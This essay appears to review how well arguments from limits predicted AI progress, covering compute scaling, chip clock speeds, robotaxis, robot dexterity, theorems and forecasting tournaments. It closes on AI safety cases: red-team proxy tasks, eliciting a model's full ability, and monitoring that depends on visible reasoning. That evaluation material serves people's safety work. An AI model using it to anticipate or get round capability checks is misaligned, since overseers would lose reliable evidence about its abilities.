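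Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from the present $40 billion a year to more than today's US GDP in less than five years. No company can sustain that growth. This is Lohn and Musser's argument with new numbers, and it is just as sound. Growth will slow, perhaps long before spending reaches that level, but the calculation does not predict what AI will be able to do when it slows.

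The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share will rise 1.6-fold a year and would go from 25% to 100% in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI notes that the industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

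Several other limits may only have moved a few years into the future:

- **Longer training runs.** These supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive while they are under way. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027.
- **Moving data between chips.** Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that this begins to restrict training above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the run that Epoch AI's other study considered feasible for 2030. Processing more examples at once might overcome it.
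- **Inference.** In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. By November the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, largely because newer chips suit the work better.

Tim Dettmers, who works on making models more efficient, argued in 2025 that chips have little room left to improve. Money has not yet run out. An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

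The sceptics' reply is a good reason to doubt that compute will grow fivefold a year through the 2030s, but a weaker reason to expect capability to stop improving, because capability improved faster after growth in compute last slowed. Compute was still growing quickly then, however, and nobody has observed what happens when it barely grows.

### The four marks for scaling

For a claim about a trend, the second mark shows whether the limit stopped the trend. The 2021 claim about ImageNet gets "partly" for blocking because networks missed the target on the official labels but passed it on the relabelled photographs. Its reason is rated "no" because the networks used far less compute than predicted. "Too early" means that the forecast's date has not arrived.

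| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Thompson and colleagues: progress will become unaffordable without much more efficient methods | Progress continued; better methods and far more spending | Yes | No | No date given | Partly |
| 2021, Thompson and colleagues: 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion | 2022, on relabelled photographs; better networks | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
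| 2022, Lohn and Musser: compute cannot keep doubling every 3.4 months for more than two or three years | Growth slowed to about fivefold a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2022, Lohn and Musser: progress will then depend more on algorithms and specialised systems than on scale | General-purpose models kept growing and improving | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| 2022, Marcus: larger networks are hitting a wall and will stay unreliable | Large gains from 2023; reliability still incomplete | Yes | Partly | No date given | Partly |
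| 2022, Villalobos and colleagues: high-quality text will probably run out before 2026 | Progress continued; filtered web text, repetition and synthetic data | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2024, Villalobos and colleagues: models will use all public text between 2026 and 2032, but developers will probably cope | Workarounds already in use | Yes | Not so far | Too early | Too early |
| 2024, Sutskever: gains from larger pretraining runs have levelled off, and other methods will take over | From 2024; reinforcement learning and inference compute, with further gains from pretraining | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
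| 2024, Epoch AI: power, chips, data and signal delays will still allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | On course in 2026 | Yes | Not so far | Too early | Too early |

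## Which limits held, and what did they stop?

The amount of compute in the largest training runs has kept rising, but an older trend, the rapid growth of processor clock speeds, stopped about twenty years ago. From 1993 to 2004, the clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose nearly 60-fold, from 66 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Over the next twenty years, it less than doubled.

### Clock speed

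In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed.

In *Dennard scaling*, engineers shrink every transistor dimension by a factor of *k*, which lets them divide the capacitance and voltage by *k* and multiply the clock speed by *k*. Each transistor then uses 1/*k*² as much power, and *k*² times as many fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

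Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage in every generation. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage. But a switched-off transistor still leaks some current, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt makes the leak at least ten times as large. The leak comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so no redesign of an ordinary transistor removes it. By about 2005 supply voltages had stopped falling, near one volt. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of *k* and speeding up the clock by the same factor multiplies the heat per square millimetre by *k*², so a typical shrink by a factor of 1.4 would double it.

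Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that, if the existing trend continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. The chip industry's roadmap from the same year still projected clock speeds of about 11 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016. Intel's desktop chips ran at under 4 gigahertz in 2010 and a little over 4 in 2016.

The limit therefore held, and it constrained programs whose steps must run in sequence. If a twentieth of a program's work must run in sequence, extra processors can make it at most twenty times as fast. The limit affected neural networks less, because most of their work is multiplications that do not depend on each other. Each graphics card that trained the 2012 ImageNet network had 512 simple processors running at about 1.5 gigahertz, less than half the speed of a good desktop chip. The RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760 processors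 running at 2.4 gigahertz. It does about 66 times as much arithmetic per second. The extra processors account for a factor of 42, and the faster clock for only 1.6.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the end of regular transistor shrinking "opened up a new golden era of chip design" because it made special-purpose chips for machine learning worth building. Anyone who predicted in 2005 that computing would stagnate because clock speeds had stopped rising would have been badly wrong.

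### Driverless cars

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Brooks keeps a list of twenty such predictions by executives, eighteen of which were due by the end of 2025. He counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote staff can help it.

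By an ordinary passenger's standard, driverless taxis exist. Alphabet's Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports regulators' data showing 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, though the cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles. The fleet has roughly doubled in a year. Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and the city-by-city figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to about 3,600.

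Some sceptics had doubted that this was possible at all. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task whose rules were too complicated for anyone to write down. Nobody did write them all down, and Waymo's cars instead rely heavily on networks that learned from recorded driving, along with detailed maps, radar and laser scanners. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at Berkeley, made a more careful claim in 2016. He expected automated driving in restricted settings fairly soon, but no car that could drive anywhere in any conditions until about 2075.

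Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate *r*, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. The estimate was sound, but it assumed a test fleet. Waymo increased its mileage by carrying passengers before it had such proof, and it now drives 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in under seventeen months.

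The evidence is already good for less severe outcomes. In 127 million miles of driving up to September 2025, Waymo counted about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

Sceptics who worried about rare events were right that driverless cars would take a long time to handle them. Brooks describes a Waymo car that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house with a long load sticking out of the back. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs, but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

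Those staff are a workaround, since a car doesn't have to handle every rare event if it can stop safely and ask someone. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. This human help makes the service possible sooner but more expensive.

Waymo's service is still restricted. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists traffic jams lasting hours on July 4 and a retreat from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In January, Brooks noted that Waymo had given no date for starting service in cities with heavy snow. It has since opened in Denver, so this winter will test how it handles snow.

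Limits in sensing delayed the companies that tried to do without laser scanners. Waymo paid for the scanners from the start, and their price later fell. Tesla relies on cameras, and in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that its taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

### A sceptic's dated record

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has worked in AI for fifty years. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" some year. He leaves the original wording unchanged, so the list is one of the best records any sceptic has kept.

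Many of Rodney Brooks's predictions have held so far. He said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also said that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. By mid-2026 he had still not seen one.

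Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction that driverless taxis would not carry passengers between places of their choosing in a major city before 2032. Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks gives himself partial credit because remote staff help the cars, but he agreed to count services with remote staff when he reviewed his 50-city prediction. Under the same rule, the 2032 prediction would be wrong by eight years.

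He also graded another of his predictions generously. He had predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would come from ideas already in print. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction. His timing was excellent, but large language models are a form of deep learning.

"No earlier than" forecasts are also easy to get right, because they stay correct however late the event happens. Brooks expected electric cars to reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, though he now calls it "wildly optimistic". His predictions with deadlines have done worse. He expected a large city to ban human drivers from a substantial area by 2031, and he now seriously doubts it will happen.

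Brooks's less formal remarks proved less accurate. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and that AI able to write better AI than people do was therefore far away. Within about five years, language models could understand code better than such a student.

### Robot hands

Lighthill's doubts in 1973 about robots matching human hand-eye coordination have held for more than fifty years. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, explained why he thought they would hold for at least another ten:

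1. People depend on touch to handle things. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.
2. Programs learned speech, images and language from data that already captured what people need in order to hear, see or read. Telephones, cameras and writing had been recording it for other purposes.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
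4. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots largely on videos of people working, which leave touch out.

Brooks supports the first step with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The experiment shows how useful touch is, but she still lit the match, which suggests that someone with good eyesight and enough practice can manage some delicate tasks with much less touch.

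Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, provided a better test. That same month, his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* challenged robot builders with household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within three months, the company Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15 tasks, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. Its robots had no force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A camera near the gripper let the program judge force from how far the knife bent or the bread squashed. Holson had chosen several tasks because he thought they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as admitting "I was wrong on all those counts". He now expects home robots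 to take at least six more years, down from at least fifteen.

The tasks also needed less data than expected. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks took under nine hours of new demonstrations, because the model had already learned from many other robot tasks. A model without that earlier training failed at all of them.

However, the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. If a chore required five such tasks and their chances of success were independent, a robot would complete it about one time in 26. Holson warned that a different table, lamp or sock might cause the robot to fail, and that each step towards more general skill seemed to need ten times the data.

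The evidence since then mostly supports Brooks about products. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reported in October that no robot could reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. HumanoidMegaHub cites a count of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. A San Francisco company has started offering home cleaning by humanoids, which Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) calls a bet that they can succeed where earlier machines struggled.

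Manufacturers are adding touch, the sense Brooks said was missing. The home robot NEO has touch sensors and force control in its hands, though Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy. A report in the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, *人形机器人开启“手足脑”极限挑战* (2026), describes touch as the industry's new area of competition. Brooks underestimated what cameras could do, but he may still be right that dependable work requires touch.

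### Theorems

Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts has a short proof. If such a program, *H*, existed, someone could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself. *D* then stops if *H* outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if *H* outputs "stops", so *H* is wrong about *D*. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what a program computes, such as whether it will ever reveal a password.

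Programmers can still design a single program so that it can be proved correct. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Eight years later Brooks called mathematical proof about AI systems "a vain hope", arguing that large teams could not prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. The seL4 proof had already ruled out many kinds of attack, provided that the hardware worked as described. Proving a large neural network safe is much harder, partly because nobody can define exactly what "safe" means.

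Other theorems concern how long a computation takes. Finding the shortest round trip through many stops is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For a hundred stops, even the delivery depot's improved program would need more than 10³³ comparisons. Yet in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter. Their program exploited regularities that real maps have but the worst cases lack. Companies that need a route quickly usually accept one that is one or two per cent longer than the shortest.

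In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues used this kind of theorem to argue that human-level AI was not close. They proved that learning to behave like a person from examples is intractable, even if the program has to do only slightly better than chance. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof allows human behaviour to follow any pattern. Real behaviour is highly structured, and learning programs depend on that structure. The same kind of proof would seem to rule out learning to translate, which programs have done. As with the perceptron theorem, the mathematics can be correct without applying to the systems people build.

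### What the lasting limits have in common

The most secure limits are narrow. Heat stopped processor clocks from getting faster, and Turing's proof ruled out a program that could check every other program. But people mainly wanted fast computing and reliable programs, which they could get in other ways.

The limits on robots and driverless cars lasted for different reasons. A translation program that gets 95% of sentences right is useful, but a car that handles only 95% of junctions is dangerous. The last few per cent consist of many unusual situations, and collecting examples of them means running physical machines for a long time. Physical hardware also improves slowly compared with chips, which have improved by factors of millions. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), estimates that robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by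 a factor of four.

How long a limit lasts also depends on whether people are producing the missing resource for some other purpose. During the half century that machine translation took, people filled the web with text for their own reasons, and video game players paid for graphics chips. Few people record what their fingertips feel, so robot companies have to pay for nearly all their own data. That is a good reason to expect household robots to take longer than chatbots did, but not to conclude that they will never come.

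### The four marks for limits that held

For the theorems, "partly" under blocking means people can solve many practical cases but not all. Brooks's taxi predictions get "none given" because he published dates without naming a specific missing resource.

| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936, Turing: no program can decide whether every program halts | Never; proofs for particular programs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
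| 1970s, common view: no fast method finds the best route in every case | Not yet; many large cases solved | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2001, Gelsinger: heat will stop chips getting faster in the old way | Not yet for clocks; parallel processors instead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2004, Levy and Murnane: nobody can write the rules for a left turn across traffic | Driverless rides from 2020; learning, maps and laser scanners | Yes | Yes | No date given | Partly |
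| 2016, Kalra and Paddock: proving safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, too many for a test fleet | Mid-2020s; large commercial fleets | Yes | Yes | No date given | Yes |
| 2016, Shladover: no car that drives anywhere in any conditions until about 2075 | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Too early | Too early |
| 2017, Brooks: programs cannot understand a page of code as well as a beginner | Early 2020s; large language models | Yes | Yes | No date given | None given |
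| 2017, Brooks: nobody can prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers | Largely by 2009; computer-checked proof | Partly | No | No | No |
| 2018, Brooks: no driverless taxis between any two points in a major US city before 2032 | 2024; with remote staff | Yes | Yes | No | None given |
| 2018, Brooks: no such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Not yet; 14 cities in September 2026 | Yes | Yes | On course | None given |
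| 2018, Brooks: no demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any home | Not by mid-2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
| 2024, van Rooij and colleagues: learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable | Unsettled | Partly | Not so far | Too early | Too early |
| 2025, Holson: some household tasks need force feedback or many-fingered hands | Three months later, as demonstrations; cameras and more training | Yes | No | No | No |
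| 2025, Brooks: robots trained without touch will not become dexterous within ten years | Not yet; some tasks done by vision alone | Yes | Yes | Too early | Too early |

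## Were those who argued from limits less accurate than other forecasters?

Many sceptics were wrong about dates, but so were many people who expected faster progress. For decades after the 1950s, the optimists made the larger errors. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated progress.

### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, none of which came true in that time. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

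Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good went further and expected an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Muehlhauser quotes most of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, Simon: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
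| 1957, Simon: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996, if a long-open problem in algebra counts as important |
| 1957, Simon: music that critics value | 1967 | Arguably the 1990s, when listeners mistook a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| 1957, Simon: psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Never, for most theories |
| 1959, Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Not by then |
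| 1965, Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Not yet |
| 1967, Minsky: few compartments of intellect beyond machines | About 1997 | Not by then |
| 1970, Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not yet |

Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected. Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in the eleven years between his first forecast and his last.

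Muehlhauser says AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than fifteen hours studying the subject and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Claude Shannon and John Pierce, who expected slower progress.

In an argument with Pierce at a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if programmed properly. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Minsky's prediction had no date, so it was as hard to refute as an undated claim that something is impossible.

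Shannon made a more precise forecast in 1963, writing that neural networks had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He noted that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons and that nobody knew how to connect more. This argument from limits included a timeframe, and it was right about both the delay and the method's eventual importance.

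Simon and Minsky were also less typical than their fame suggests. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% correctly thought they would take longer. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical scientists had less reason to publish forecasts, which would make the surviving quotations more optimistic than scientists were overall.

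The sceptics therefore predicted more accurately what machines would do in the next ten or twenty years. But Simon was closer to the truth than Dreyfus about what machines would eventually do, since computers went on to win at chess and prove new theorems.

### The 2022 tournament

Modern forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them specialists and some of them *superforecasters*, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

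| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the specialists' was 24.6%. Language models produced all four results, so these are not independent tests.

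The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million. So the low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about technology.

### The eighteen months to October 2026

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the following eighteen months. Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. One measure was the *time horizon* used by the research group METR. This is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

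| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, the mathematics test | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

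Todd expected more progress than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what these executives promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

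Todd is not a neutral scorer, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But the scores are public, and Todd acknowledges two forecasts that missed badly. The article also reports that most cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a software repair test (88%, against a result of 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion,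 about half the true figure.

The FrontierMath forecast benefited from OpenAI announcing its o3 model while people were still answering, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's score was already higher than the median that people who answered before the announcement had forecast for a year later.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest recent error about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that the median estimate was about 2054.

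AI solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and others have verified the proof (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). The researchers' median forecast was about thirty years, but it took less than two, a proportionally larger error than Simon's about chess. However, half of the researchers gave earlier dates than the median, and many were probably very unsure of their answers.

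The LEAP experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and their colleagues, reports that the median forecast of 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, also on the panel, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly out of doubt that success on problems with known answers would carry over to new discoveries.

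Other low forecasts rested on similar reasons. One was the base rate, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Another was an argument from limits, made by a specialist who said that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics at all. That argument failed within about a year. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

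### Luu's scoring of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry, has a much worse record than the tournament forecasters. In September 2026, Luu checked his predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

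*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes more of Luu's list. Zitron thought the programming company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He expected the AI bubble to burst by the middle of 2026. Luu found mistakes in predictions up to November 2025, and most later ones were too vague to test or not yet due.

Zitron also argued from a limit on training data, writing in *Bubble Trouble* in 2024 that AI needed more high-quality data than existed "to progress past the point we're currently at". He dismissed synthetic data because training on it can degrade a model, but synthetic data worked well where a program could check the answers.

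Many people who expected rapid progress agreed with Zitron that data was short. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI companies had already used up nearly all human knowledge. Zitron took his figures from Pablo Villalobos, who thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage, and Zitron's mistake was to rule that out.

But one commentator is a weak sample of sceptics. Luu chose Zitron because people cite him often, and writers can attract readers through anger as well as accuracy. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, complains that news outlets keep interviewing Zitron when better-qualified and more accurate critics are available. Zitron's predictions also rest on one belief, that AI has little real use, so they tend to fail together. Many concern company finances, which can worsen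 while the technology improves. The dated predictions of Brooks, another sceptic, have done far better.

### Fast forecasts that failed

Some forecasts from the same years overestimated the speed of progress. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, notes that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and compares this to Musk's repeated promises about driverless cars.

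AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small independent website, counts one success, the gold medal in mathematics, among five prominent forecasts that have come due. The failures include Musk's forecast for 2025 and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The other two are a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025 and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts picked for being prominent are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that forecasts of faster progress were not always more accurate.

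More careful optimists overestimated progress by less. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the leading company's at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

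### Trends, experts and named limits

The 2022 tournament also tested two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither superforecasters nor specialists, taken individually, beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was about as accurate as extending the trend. These results cover all 38 questions with known answers. Many of those questions were about rare events and slow changes, where assuming no change is hard to beat, but that rule would have done very badly on the AI tests.

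Epoch AI drew a similar lesson from its survey. Some forecasters who explained their low estimates for the cybersecurity test had cited the test's difficulty and had not extended the trend in its scores.

Extrapolating a trend works only if the forecaster picks the right one. Williams cites METR's finding that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019, but every three to four months from 2024. Over eighteen months, the horizon grows about 6-fold on the slower trend and about 35-fold on the faster one, assuming it doubles every three and a half months. Todd's early forecasts were often too low because they fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

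Forecasts also depend on whether they assume linear or exponential growth. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% after another year, while doubling every six months gives 16%. Shannon wrote in 1963 that people extrapolate in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative".

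Extrapolation also fails when growth meets a real limit. It led the chip industry to project 29-gigahertz processors and led some people to expect that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. In both cases the people who identified the limit were right, but they were forecasting the growth of a resource. Sceptics who went on to predict what AI would be unable to do were much less reliable. An analysis for Open Philanthropy similarly found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of compute.

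Expert judgement has been unstable. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 296 AI researchers in 2019 when machines would do nearly all economically important tasks better than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The 49 researchers who had also answered a similar question in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models began to improve quickly. With so few people, the shift may be due to chance.

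The wording of the question mattered too. People asked for the year matching a given probability gave dates 57% sooner than people asked for the probability at a given year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that gave a date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than a similar survey one year before.

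None of this evidence measures the accuracy of arguments from limits separately from other reasoning. Tournaments score probabilities, and most forecasters never publish their reasons. A superforecaster may have given the gold medal a 2% chance because of a specific limit of language models, or because dramatic events are rare. Many forecasters also combine a trend with a guess about when it will end. The comparison with Simon and Minsky is even weaker, because nobody in the 1960s asked optimists and sceptics the same questions with specific dates.

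Recent accuracy is also a poor way to choose between long-term forecasts. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The next group of questions from that tournament comes due in 2030.

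## Which safety arguments rest on a present limit, and how have they fared?

Developers and governments must decide how dangerous an AI system is long before forecasts about 2030 can be checked, and many of their decisions rely on a present limit. A developer may release a model because it is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, or because a novice could not carry out its instructions in a laboratory. A legislature may regulate only the largest training runs. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself often point to a shortage of chips, and some plans for monitoring AI assume that models must write out long reasoning to do difficult work.

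### What an inability argument claims

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI. In their scheme, an inability argument claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it without restrictions. It has six steps:

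1. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. For each way, the team designs a harmless *proxy task*, such as answering questions about weapons development. A model that fails the proxy task should also be unable to do the real thing.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on human demonstrations.
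4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay incapable for as long as people use it.
6. Attackers will not think of much better strategies than the red team did.

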